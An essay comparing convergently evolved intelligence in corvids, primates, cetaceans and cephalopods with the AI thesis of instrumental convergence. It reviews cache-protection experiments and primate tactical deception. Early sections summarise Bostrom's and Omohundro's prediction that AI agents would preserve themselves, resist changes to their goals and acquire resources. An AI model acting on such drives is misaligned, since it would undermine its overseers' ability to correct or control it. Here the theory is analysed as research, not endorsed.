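# What convergently evolved animal intelligence suggests about instrumentally convergent behavior

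## Instrumental convergence, convergent evolution and the four animal groups

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. The thesis comes from the literature on artificial intelligence (AI), where writers use it to predict what a machine might do when nobody knows its final goals.

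Animals offer a partial check on the idea of instrumental convergence. Corvids (the crow family), primates, cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and their relatives) evolved intelligence largely independently. Biologists have reported hiding food, giving misleading signals and attacking rivals jointly in some of these animals but not in others. A behavior that appears in distantly related groups is probably useful to many kinds of agent. Comparing these groups with those that lack the behavior helps to identify the conditions that produce it.

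### What the thesis predicts

In two papers in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any kind would have "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, avoid harm and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom kept the idea and named it instrumental convergence, but he objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that we would not normally say people have a drive to file a tax return. People with all sorts of ambitions file one because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with those ambitions.

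In Bostrom's version, certain things raise the odds of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This prediction depends on agents noticing that these things are useful, which Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to do more often, other things being equal. An animal's useful behavior need not depend on such recognition, since natural selection can equip a creature with a useful habit whose use it never grasps.

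He names five categories. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goals unchanged, since a future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Improving its cognition leads to better decisions, and better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever it wants. Resources such as space, matter and energy can be useful for almost any project.

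Bostrom's caveats about instrumental convergence matter more for animals than for the superintelligent machine he mostly has in mind. Thinking takes a lot of energy, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has found a suitable rock and attached itself for good. An agent may benefit from changing its goals if that makes it a more credible partner. Gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to use them, or whose competitors are as powerful as it is. Bostrom develops his argument for unlimited resource acquisition for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, and concedes that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates matters in ways nobody yet fully understands.

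Of hoarding, deception and coalition building, only hoarding is plainly on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, as a form of resource acquisition. Deceiving a rival or recruiting a partner serves those goals indirectly, by helping an animal get resources or stay alive when others want the same things. Because animals nearly always have rivals, the evidence from animals bears least on the lone superintelligence of Bostrom's main argument and most on the case he left open, in which there are many agents.

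### Convergence and homology

Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, but both have a torpedo-shaped body with a fin on the back, a shape that moves through water with little drag. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, usually under similar selection pressures. Selection pressures are features of the environment or of social life that lead animals with certain traits to leave more descendants than others. Cattle, sheep and deer, by contrast, all have hooves because they descend from one hoofed ancestor, and similarity of this sort is called homology. *Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) defines a homologous trait as one that biologists can trace back to the common ancestor without interruption. The dolphin's shape is not homologous with the shark's, because the line that led to dolphins was interrupted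 by four-legged land animals that lacked that shape.

If forty species inherited a trait from one ancestor, evolution produced it once. That they all kept it is some evidence that the trait is generally useful, but hardly more than one species would provide. A separate origin is stronger evidence, because the trait evolved again in a different body with a different history. Many corvids store food, for example, but Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, think it likely that their common ancestor already did. If so, food storing in jays and ravens has a single origin. Biologists guard against double counting with phylogenetic comparative analysis, a statistical comparison of species that accounts for their shared ancestry.

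To claim convergence, researchers have to show that the common ancestor lacked the trait, which is hard for behavior because it rarely fossilizes. *Convergent? Minds?* argues that comparing two species is not enough, and that researchers also have to know how the trait is distributed among their relatives and map it onto the evolutionary tree. This can reveal unexpected histories, such as lineages that are similarly simple because each has lost a more complex ability.

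Whether a similarity counts as convergent also depends on the level of comparison. Seed and colleagues use the wings of birds, bats and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles) as an analogy for minds. A bird's wing extends all the bones of the forelimb, whereas elongated fingers support the wings of bats and pterosaurs. The three groups evolved wings independently, so the wings are convergent as wings, but they are homologous as forelimbs because all three groups descend from an animal with front legs.

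### Four groups and their brains

Seed and colleagues note that researchers usually identify intelligence in animals by exclusion, looking for flexible behavior or new solutions that neither inborn routines nor simple learning seems to explain. All four groups have members that meet this loose standard. Their family tree has three splits of very different ages.

The deepest split separates cephalopods from the other groups. Scientific American puts it more than 600 million years ago and says their last common ancestor probably resembled a worm, with a very simple nervous system and patches of light-sensitive cells. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024) uses genetic differences and fossils to estimate that the large group containing both molluscs and vertebrates originated 569 to 582 million years ago.

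Birds and mammals diverged much later. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) places their last common ancestor about 324 million years ago, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes it as a lizardlike animal. Primates and cetaceans are more closely related, since both are placental mammals. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference* estimates that living placentals began to diverge 86 to 100 million years ago, while *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates* estimates 66 to 70 million years ago. Primates and cetaceans belong to the same main branch of placentals, so they split after that first divergence under either estimate.

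The differences between the brains roughly track these dates. Primates and cetaceans both have a neocortex, a sheet of neurons, typically six layers deep, that covers most of the mammalian forebrain. Some cetacean brains are enormous (a sperm whale's weighs about 9 kilograms). *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007) argues that the cetacean cortex evolved very differently from the primate cortex.

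Birds have no neocortex. The upper part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons, which anatomists a century ago took as a sign that bird behavior was largely reflex. *Conscious birds* (2025) reports that researchers have since found layers and columns in the bird pallium, but only in areas that process sensory information. Corvid and parrot brains are also small, weighing between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. Denser packing partly makes up for this. Güntürkün and colleagues cite counts showing that a bird brain holds about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as a primate brain. In songbirds, the group that includes corvids, 78 percent of the neurons are in the pallium, compared with 19 percent in the cortex of primates. A raven still has fewer pallial neurons than a chimpanzee, 1.2 billion compared with 7.4 billion.

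The octopus matches neither plan. Its central brain forms a ring around the esophagus, and *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* lists 25 major lobes in it. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) gives a figure of around 500 million neurons for the whole animal. *The Cosmic Zoo* places two-thirds of the neurons outside the brain, in the nerve cords that run through the arms.

### How separate the origins are

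The modern comparison of crows and apes goes back to *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004). As Seed and colleagues summarize the argument, corvids resemble apes in having large brains for their body size, with the extra volume in the nidopallium and mesopallium, parts of the bird pallium that seem to serve the functions of the primate neocortex. Some corvids also make tools and maneuver socially, abilities that researchers had regarded as hallmarks of ape intelligence. Because bird and mammal brains are organized so differently, any real similarity in intelligence would have to be convergent. But in 2009, Seed, Emery and Clayton still listed as open questions whether similar conditions had produced intelligence in both groups and whether similar mental processes lay behind it.

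The behavioral similarity, at least, has held up. Güntürkün and colleagues report that ravens do about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a battery of tests designed for primates, except in spatial tasks. They propose that smart birds and smart mammals separately evolved four features: many neurons in the areas that link sensation to action, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those linking areas, and a flexible form of working memory. Perhaps complex cognition is hard to get without them. But two lineages are weak evidence for a general rule, and octopuses would be the obvious animals to test it on.

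Roth (2015), in *Convergent evolution of complex brains and high intelligence*, extends the comparison to the whole animal kingdom and finds that complex brains and high intelligence evolved independently in some insects, octopuses, bony fish (such as cichlids), corvids and parrots, cetaceans, elephants and primates. In every case, high intelligence goes with a brain center that combines information from several senses, but the center differs between groups: the mushroom bodies in insects, the vertical lobe in octopuses, the pallium in birds and the cortex in primates. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* (2025) finds complex brains in only three of about 34 phyla of bilaterian animals, and among molluscs only in the cephalopods, so there are few distantly related cases to compare.

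Researchers have long disputed whether the dorsal ventricular ridge, a region of the bird forebrain, evolved independently of the mammalian neocortex. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in the two structures resemble each other, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different zones of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 re-examined the question with newer methods.

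Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tracked when and where neurons form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, the basic sensory circuit is a relay of three neurons. The first receives input from the thalamus (a hub deeper in the brain), the second integrates it, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. The finished relays look alike but develop differently. The team injected chick embryos at several ages with a substance that marks newly formed cells, and found that the receiving neurons form first in the ridge, whereas in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The ridge also grows from a different embryonic zone than the neocortex, as Puelles had held. The team argues that the circuits are not homologous, because homologous circuits should share a developmental history.

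*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi et al., 2025) compares an atlas of chicken cell types with those of mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, match across the animals. Excitatory neurons match in the hippocampal region but have diverged elsewhere. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025) examines the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. It also finds that the inhibitory neurons are highly similar and the excitatory neurons less consistently so. Among the excitatory neurons, those in the bird mesopallium and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex match most closely.

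Specialists disagreed about whether the results supported Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the papers, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view, and Fernando García-Moreno, whose laboratory did the work on chicks and geckos, said that both were right. The disagreement matters less for crow intelligence than it may seem. The birds in all three studies were chickens. According to counts cited by Güntürkün and colleagues, crows have more neurons than chickens or pigeons in the areas that link sensation to action. The simplest reading is that these extra neurons evolved within birds, long after the split from mammals. Even if Karten was right about the circuit, crows and apes would have elaborated it separately.

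Independence is a matter of degree, and all vertebrates share a good deal. Güntürkün and Bugnyar trace the basic wiring of the subpallium, the lower part of the cerebrum, to an ancestor of lampreys and humans that lived about 535 million years ago. Its largest component, the striatum, helps animals choose actions and learn from reward, which are important for pursuing any goal. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes forebrain cell populations that have stayed much the same across vertebrates, even though their forebrains are laid out differently. Osvath and colleagues warn in *Animal Behavior and Cognition* that such starting points might prove as important as selection pressures. When two lineages start with similar traits and then change in similar ways, biologists call this parallel evolution, and it is weaker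 evidence than convergence from different starting points.

Primates and cetaceans are the least independent pair, because both started with a mammalian brain and with mothers that nurse their young. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, still considers them a compelling case of convergence and attributes this more to social pressures than to physical surroundings. Cephalopods are the most independent of the four groups, but sources disagree about whether their nervous systems became centralized separately from those of vertebrates. According to *Cephalopod Brains*, centralization evolved more than five separate times, including in molluscs and in the vertebrate lineage. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* favors a single origin in the ancestor that humans share with worms and cephalopods. On either view, that ancestor had nothing like the brain of an octopus or a crow. However,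 cephalopods mostly live alone, as *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) stresses, so they are of little use for studying partnerships.

### Deception, caching and coalitions

An animal practices tactical deception when it uses a normal behavior in a context where another individual is likely to misread it, to the deceiver's advantage. For example, a monkey might give its alarm call when there is no predator, then eat the food that others drop as they flee. Caching, or hoarding, is storing food for later use. A coalition is two or more individuals acting together against a third in a contest, and an alliance is a lasting relationship in which the same individuals repeatedly form coalitions. Two males that join forces once to drive off a rival are a coalition, and they become an alliance if they do so year after year.

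These definitions cover what an animal does and what it gains, but not the mental process behind the behavior. For example, a jay may move its food to a new hiding place after another bird has watched it. The jay may be following an inborn rule that spread because birds with the rule lost less food. It may have learned from earlier thefts. Or it may be capable of perspective-taking, which means responding to what another individual can see or know, beyond its visible behavior. The food is equally safe in each case. Güntürkün and Bugnyar point out that similar behavior need not reflect the same mental mechanism. They suspect that deception and cooperation each draw on several abilities, which may be more advanced in one species than in another.

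If selection keeps producing a habit in separate lineages, that supports Bostrom's claim about usefulness, regardless of what the animals understand. His claim about what intelligent agents will pursue also requires evidence that an animal hides food or seeks out a partner because of what it expects to gain. But selection can also turn a useful behavior into a final goal. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives seem to place some value on survival for its own sake, and a bird may likewise simply want to hide things, however well hiding serves its survival. Watching wild animals rarely shows whether they expect a gain or simply want to perform the behavior. Experimenters learn more by changing what a rival could have seen while keeping the rival's visible behavior the same.

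## Jays and ravens that guard hidden food from thieves

Many corvid species remember where they saw another bird hide food and steal it once the owner has left. Biologists call this pilfering, and they use the term "cache protection" for any behavior that lowers the risk of it.

*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) describes how ravens with a rival nearby finish their caches faster, hide food behind obstacles, put off caching until the rival has gone, and keep away from caches they have already made. California scrub-jays, called western scrub-jays in older papers, prefer to cache in the shade, behind barriers or far from a watcher. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* describes how jays that cannot conceal the spot at the time move the food later, when they are alone, which researchers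 call re-caching.

Most of this guarding is concealment rather than tactical deception, because it limits what a thief can learn without giving it anything to misread. Re-caching comes closer to deception because it leaves the thief with an outdated memory of where the food is, although no thief is there to misread the move itself.

Eurasian jays prefer to cache food far from a dominant jay, and *Caching at a distance* (Legg, Ostojić and Clayton, 2016) found that this preference was specific to caching. Each of seven jays could move among three compartments in a row, with peanuts in the middle one and a sand tray in each of the other two. A fourth compartment at the end of the row held a dominant jay in one session and was empty in another. When the dominant jay was there, the median jay cached four peanuts in the far compartment and none in the near one. In private, the jays used both. Because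 Eurasian jays are territorial and tolerate each other poorly, they might have been keeping their distance from the dominant jay whatever they were doing, rather than protecting their food. But when the team later offered powdered peanuts, which a jay can eat but not cache, the jays no longer favored the far compartment.

Cache protection does not seem to require living in large groups. Clark's nutcrackers are fairly solitary but still protect their caches, though Legg and colleagues note that two studies disagree on whether they cache farther from a watcher. *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* cites a test of memory for other birds' hiding places. Ravens, which cache often, did better than chance, while jackdaws, which are more social but rarely cache, did not. Dependence on stored food may matter more than group size.

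### Scrub-jays with and without experience of stealing

In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported an experiment with 21 hand-raised scrub-jays. Each jay received a bowl of wax worms and an ice-cube tray filled with sand. In some sessions a jay in the next cage could watch it hide the worms, and in others a towel blocked the view. Three hours later the jay got back its tray and a new one, and could dig up its worms in private.

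In an earlier experiment, seven of the jays had watched another bird cache food and then stolen it, seven had stolen food without seeing the owner hide it, and seven had watched but never had the chance to steal. Both groups that had stolen re-cached much more food after another bird had watched them cache than after they had cached in private, mostly in new places. Birds that had stolen without watching re-cached 44 percent of the worms they recovered after being watched and 9 percent after caching in private. For birds that had watched but never stolen, the figures were 10 and 6 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

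Emery and Clayton had the birds that had both watched and stolen fill one tray in front of another jay and a second tray in private, one straight after the other. When the birds later got both trays back at once, they re-cached 45 percent of the food they recovered from the watched tray and 4 percent of the food from the private one. General nervousness after being watched would not explain this difference, so the birds evidently remembered something about each tray.

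In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) interpret the result as experience projection, meaning that a jay that has stolen food uses its own past to predict what a watcher will do. They admit they are puzzled that birds that had stolen food without seeing its owner hide it also protected their caches. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, still presents the result as birds drawing on their knowledge as thieves.

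The result is less secure than its fame suggests, because each group had only seven birds and the statistical tests compared each group's watched and private sessions rather than comparing thieves with non-thieves. Still, the gap between 44 and 10 percent is wide enough to take seriously. Researchers disagree about what the experience taught the birds. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli hold that scrub-jays have simply learned to re-cache when another bird watches. *After 150 years of watching* points out that this account and the perspective-taking account start from the same experiences.

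### The gaze-cue objection and the peephole experiment

A rival that can see a cache usually has its head turned toward it. A jay might learn that food tends to vanish after another bird has faced it, and might guard such food without understanding that the other bird sees. Most experiments can't distinguish this learned response from an understanding of seeing, because what a rival can see and where its head points change together. Removing the rival before the jay recovers its food does not separate the two explanations either. Bugnyar and colleagues note that Emery and Clayton's jays had seen the rival while caching and could have been responding to a memory of its gaze.

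Bugnyar and colleagues tried to get around this with an experiment in which the ravens could hear a rival but never see one. They tested ten hand-raised ravens in Austria, using two adjoining rooms. The wooden wall between the rooms had two windows with covers, and each cover had a peephole two centimeters across.

The experimenters first recorded how each raven cached cheese and dog food with another raven next door. In the observed condition, the windows were open and the birds could see each other. In the non-observed condition, the window covers and peepholes were closed, but the birds could still hear each other. The ravens spent longer on their caches when the other bird couldn't see them, and they returned more often to improve them.

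Next, each raven learned what a peephole was for. A person in the other room called the bird's name and showed it a piece of cheese through the hole. While the raven watched, the person buried the cheese in the sand, then opened the door to let the raven search. The raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds, twice in a row, on two consecutive days. One male seemed afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. None of the remaining nine birds had looked through a peephole from a rival's side of the wall, or watched another raven use one.

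In the peephole condition, the window covers were shut, one peephole was open and the room next door was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played a raven's call just before the food arrived, wingbeats about 30 seconds later, and another call during the second minute. The team had recorded these sounds from ravens that could not see into the caching room, so they gave no sign that a bird was watching.

In the peephole condition, the ravens finished their caches faster than in the non-observed condition (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve them (P = 0.024). A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Neither measure differed significantly between the peephole and observed conditions. The difference in caching time was close to significant, though (P = 0.08),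 so the ravens may not have treated an open peephole quite like an open window.

Bugnyar and colleagues also checked where the ravens hid their food. A peephole exposes only part of a room, so a raven that understood what its rival could see could have hidden food in the rest. The ravens made an average of 1.78 caches in the exposed area and 2.78 outside it, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.297). Some individuals avoided the exposed side, and with fewer than five caches per bird on average, the test could have missed a modest preference. As a group, though, the ravens responded to the possibility of being watched but did not reliably work out which part of the room the rival could see.

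Emery and Clayton call the experiment a significant step forward but raise several problems. Speed and repeat visits are not typical measures of cache protection, and the more obvious protective behaviors did not differ between conditions. The experimenters had chosen those two measures because both differed between observed and non-observed caching at the start, which is reasonable but makes the choice depend on the data. The peepholes were also low enough that a raven might have looked through and found the room empty. Hearing a bird it could not see is also a strange situation that might make a raven generally wary.

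Bugnyar and colleagues answer the wariness explanation fairly well. The ravens did not cache less in the peephole condition, and they went back to look at their caches about as often as in the other conditions. They only touched the caches less. Avoiding touch makes sense because earlier work had found that ravens searching for hidden food ignore where another bird is looking but notice what it touches. However, the non-observed trials used live ravens and the peephole trials used recordings, and no trial combined recordings with closed peepholes. Such a trial would have separated the effect of the open hole from that of the loudspeaker.

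### Stress and faulty memory

Re-caching might not be about thieves at all. A computer model by van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, produces it from stress and mistaken memories. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others.)

The "virtual bird" forms a memory each time it caches or searches at a site, and its memories are stronger for sites it has used often or recently. Being watched causes stress, and a stressed bird sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and hides it elsewhere. It therefore ends the session remembering more hiding places than there are worms. When it searches later, alone, it finds nothing more often than a bird that cached in private, and those failures cause more stress. The model weights each remembered search by the strength of the memory. Once failures make up more than 60 percent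 of the weighted total for a tray, the bird re-caches any worm it finds there.

The virtual bird does not remember whether anyone watched it, yet it re-caches more after a watched session, just as Emery and Clayton's jays did. It also re-caches more after a dominant bird watches than after a subordinate one does, because the programmers made dominant watchers more stressful. It re-caches proportionally more from the tray that was nearer the watcher because the model's one social rule, a preference for caching far from other birds, leaves few worms in that tray, so searches there fail more often.

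Van der Vaart and colleagues adjusted the model's settings to match the real birds, so the fit shows only that stress could produce these patterns. They also suggest why only thieves re-cached in the 2001 experiment. A jay in the next cage cannot normally reach the food, but a jay that has stolen from another bird's tray knows that trays move between cages, so it would have more reason to find a neighbor stressful.

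Bugnyar and colleagues reply that stress should have made their ravens cache more and revisit more when observed, but the ravens revisited less. This is some evidence against stress as a general explanation of cache protection. It is only weak evidence against van der Vaart and colleagues' model, because they built it for scrub-jays, which often cache more in company, and noted that other corvids usually cache less.

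*Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (Thom and Clayton, 2013) reports the better test. Eight jays each cached peanut halves twice in the same tray, once in front of another jay and once in private. Marks on the peanuts showed which session they came from. The jays later re-cached more of the peanuts they had hidden in front of the other jay. The model doesn't easily explain this result, because a failed search should make a bird re-cache whatever is nearby, and peanuts from both sessions lay side by side.

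Thom and Clayton then tested the response to a real loss by letting the jays hide peanuts in a tray and emptying it out of the birds' sight. At recovery, each bird received 40 new peanuts, a new tray and either the emptied tray or, for comparison, a tray in which it had never had food to hide. The jays avoided the emptied tray (P = 0.007), so they had apparently noticed the loss, but they did not cache more peanuts overall (P = 0.730).

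With eight birds, the experiments could have missed a small effect of stress. Thom and Clayton also tested only one of the model's four main predictions, and they did not count how often the jays moved food during the first session, where the model's chain of errors begins. But losing everything ought to be more stressful than a few memory lapses, so the result counts heavily against the model as published. Neither experiment rules out a looser version suggested by van der Vaart and colleagues, in which being watched might lead a jay to associate stress with its memory of particular caches, and the jay later re-caches those without thinking about theft.

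### The Eurasian jay replications

The evidence that Eurasian jays respond to what a rival sees or wants came mainly from two experiments at the University of Cambridge. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, Legg and Clayton (2014) gave six jays two trays behind a T-shaped barrier with one transparent arm and one opaque arm. The jays put a larger share of their peanuts behind the opaque arm when another jay was watching than when they were alone (P = 0.03).

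*Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays* (Ostojić, Legg and colleagues, 2017) tested whether jays adjust which food they hide to an observing bird's appetite. A bird that has eaten its fill of one food wants less of it but is still interested in others. Sixteen scrub-jays and Eurasian jays shifted their caching toward whichever food the observer had just eaten, which it was therefore less likely to steal. They did this even when they had not seen the observer eat. Something in the observer's behavior during caching was probably enough to guide them, so the experiment is not strong evidence that jays represent another bird's desires.

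Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, built on both results by testing whether jays could combine what a rival sees with what it wants. In the first experiment, seven jays had one kind of nut and a choice between a visible and a hidden tray. They should have used the hidden tray most when the observer still wanted that nut. Instead, the median jay put 17 percent of its caches there in that case and 50 percent when the observer had eaten its fill, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.21). In the second experiment, seven jays had two kinds of nut and one tray, behind either a clear or an opaque barrier. Their choice of nut did not significantly depend on the observer's appetite or view.

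The team then tried to reproduce the original effects. A shortened version of the barrier experiment produced no significant effect, so they repeated the full procedure, this time including birds from the original colony. The median jay put 50 percent of its caches out of view when watched and 44 percent when alone (P = 0.56). A fifth experiment, on appetite, also failed to reproduce the earlier finding. In four of seven tests across the five experiments, the results did not go in the predicted direction. Clayton had worked on both original studies and Ostojić on the second, so unfamiliarity with the methods is unlikely to explain the failures.

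Tests with so few birds will often miss a real but moderate tendency. Amodio and colleagues mostly used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the birds by how much their behavior changed between two conditions and checks whether the larger changes go mostly in one direction. With seven birds and a test that allows for a change in either direction, a result is significant only if all the birds change in the same direction, or if there is a single exception whose change is among the two smallest.

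The original barrier result was also only narrowly significant. Legg and Clayton compared it with every possible way of swapping the "watched" and "private" labels within each bird's data. Six birds give 64 arrangements, and a P value of 0.03 means that only two of them produced a difference as large as the real one. The test was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Small experiments that do clear the threshold tend to overestimate an effect, especially if negative results go unpublished. Amodio and colleagues report that one earlier attempt to replicate the appetite finding had also failed and was never published. *The elusive perspective of a food thief* (Zeiträg and Jacobs, 2021) describes publication bias and small samples as common problems throughout comparative psychology.

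The jays may also have changed since the original studies. They were about five years older, and the laboratory had always given them their caches back untouched, so they may have learned that food in the test compartments was safe. In the raven experiment, by contrast, other ravens came in after every trial and searched for the food. If cache protection depends on a continuing threat of theft, the Cambridge jays had less and less reason to show it. This explanation is hard to test because, as of 2021, no other laboratory kept Eurasian jays.

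### How much of the case is perspective-taking

The evidence that these birds protect their caches is fairly strong. Several experiments, including Thom and Clayton's replication, have found that scrub-jays re-cache food after another bird has watched them hide it. Ravens cache differently when other birds are present, and Eurasian jays cached at a distance in an experiment that controlled well for a general dislike of neighbors. The failed replications weaken the narrower claim that Eurasian jays choose hiding places or foods according to what a rival can see or wants to eat. They do not show that the jays are incapable of this, and they do not undermine the scrub-jay and raven results. Much of this work comes from one laboratory, however, so independent replications are more valuable than usual.

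The evidence for perspective-taking is much weaker. The best comes from one experiment with nine ravens, and no one seems to have published a repeat of it, or a new test of the Eurasian jay results, by late 2026. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these abilities develop. Young ravens begin to follow another's gaze around a barrier at about six months, around the same time they start hiding behind barriers to cache. Both behaviors might depend on a grasp of what others can see, but they could also appear together for other reasons. Recent field studies of ravens and Florida scrub-jays suggest that experience shapes where young birds cache, but Miller and colleagues caution that observation alone can hardly identify the mechanism.

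For instrumental convergence, a jay's experience may matter more than whether it understands what other birds can see. The 2001 result suggests that a jay starts re-caching only after it has learned something about theft, rather than simply following an inborn rule. That makes the jay more like the kind of agent Bostrom has in mind.

Amodio and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that scrub-jays have a compulsion to cache that rewards and losses barely affect, and a separate system that adjusts their choices to what they find when they return to their caches. In one experiment, the birds learned to stop caching in a place from which their food kept disappearing, as long as a safe place would be available immediately afterwards. Hiding food therefore looks more like a final goal for these birds, while choosing a safe place for it looks more like an instrumental one.

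## Deception among monkeys and apes

A jay guarding its food mainly has to outwit thieves. Monkeys and apes spend years with the same companions and compete with them for food, mates and rank, so they have many more chances to mislead one another. They also have more to lose, because companions may stop believing a monkey that gives false alarms too often and may stop helping it in fights. Deception within a group should therefore be rare and subtle. For a long time, primatologists who had seen an incident or two mostly told colleagues instead of publishing.

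### The field reports

For *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) collected sightings of deception by sending a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They kept all 75 records they received, including some they found dubious, and added a few published cases. They sorted these into thirteen tactics in five groups: concealing something, distracting a rival, giving a false impression, using a third animal against a rival, and deflecting a rival onto a bystander.

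In one recorded case, Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes moving about two meters to a spot behind a rock, staying seated the whole time. There she began to groom a young male, which the group's leader often does not tolerate. Watching from a cliff above, Kummer judged that the leader could see her tail, back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male, who sat bent over. The leader probably thought she was resting.

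Whiten and Byrne saw a young chacma baboon approach an adult female who was feeding on a patch of loose turf. She did not threaten it, but the youngster screamed. The group's only adult male came running, the female retreated, and the youngster ate the food. The same thing happened twice more within minutes, and the last time the male chased the female for 20 meters and lunged as if to bite her.

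At Gombe in Tanzania, Frans Plooij saw a chimpanzee try to deceive another and then be deceived by it. Researchers there fed chimpanzees bananas from metal boxes, which they opened from a distance and only when a single animal was present. A box had just opened for one chimpanzee when another appeared at the edge of the clearing. The first closed the box, walked a few meters away, sat down and looked around as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched until the first chimpanzee opened the box again. Then it came back and took the bananas.

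Several commentaries printed with the article offered simpler explanations. The sociologist John Baldwin argued that an animal might deceive another by accident, gain something, and repeat what it did. A young baboon could first scream out of real fear, find that the female leaves and the food is free, and scream again later without any idea of what the male believes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought most of the cases were weak evidence that animals think about other minds. He wrote that an animal can stay out of a rival's line of sight much as a hunter stays downwind of its prey, without any notion of what the rival thinks. The gaze-cue objection to the raven experiments rests on a similar point.

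The psychologist Irwin Bernstein attacked the method itself. He pointed out that if he asked people for dreams about someone who then had an accident, he would get plenty of replies, but they would prove nothing without a count of the dreams that no accident followed. Whiten and Byrne had already conceded much of this. One of their records describes a gorilla that built six nests in about 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that seemed to interest her. She may usually have built that many, and without a record of how often gorillas do this when no infant is near, nobody can tell whether the nests were a ruse.

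Whiten and Byrne accepted that no single observation settles whether a species deceives on purpose. A collection of observations, however, can show that a tactic recurs. Yukimaru Sugiyama, for example, reported that over 27 years he had seen more than 50 cases of Japanese macaques escaping a higher-ranking animal by attacking a bystander. Coincidence is a poor explanation when observers working separately describe the same tactic in different groups.

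A collection of records is much less useful for comparing species. Whiten and Byrne sent questionnaires to 59 people who studied baboons, macaques and their relatives, but to only 12 who studied chimpanzees and 2 who studied orangutans. Chimpanzees appeared in records of nine of the thirteen tactics, and gorillas in records of two. Chimpanzees might be cleverer, or they might be better observed, since all the chimpanzee records came from animals that people kept or fed. Alternatively, gorillas might have few chances to deceive and little to gain by it, because they live in small, stable family groups.

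Byrne and Whiten later enlarged the catalogue and adjusted it for how much researchers had studied each group. Their 1992 paper *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* found disproportionately many records from baboons and especially chimpanzees, and none from strepsirhines, the branch that includes lemurs. The records in which one animal seemed to attribute intentions to another came mainly from great apes.

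### Deception and the size of the neocortex

In 2004 Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to test the "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, which holds that the challenges of social life, including deception, drove the expansion of the primate brain. Social intelligence is hard to measure, so they used the deception records as a measure of social skill, according to the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around*. They compared 18 species from all the major branches of primates and found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* describes the study as the most rigorous test of the hypothesis up to then.

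If neocortex size is a fair stand-in for intelligence, then at least for deception, this finding fits Bostrom's expectation that more intelligent agents will recognize useful means more often.

The correlation could have other explanations. Observers may be readier to see cunning in a chimpanzee than in a lemur, and Whiten and Byrne had wondered whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists keen to find cleverness. Species with a large neocortex might also lead the kind of social life in which deception is useful. In that case, the brain might help an animal deceive, but its social life would determine whether it had any reason to.

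### Hidden matings, false alarms and concealed stones

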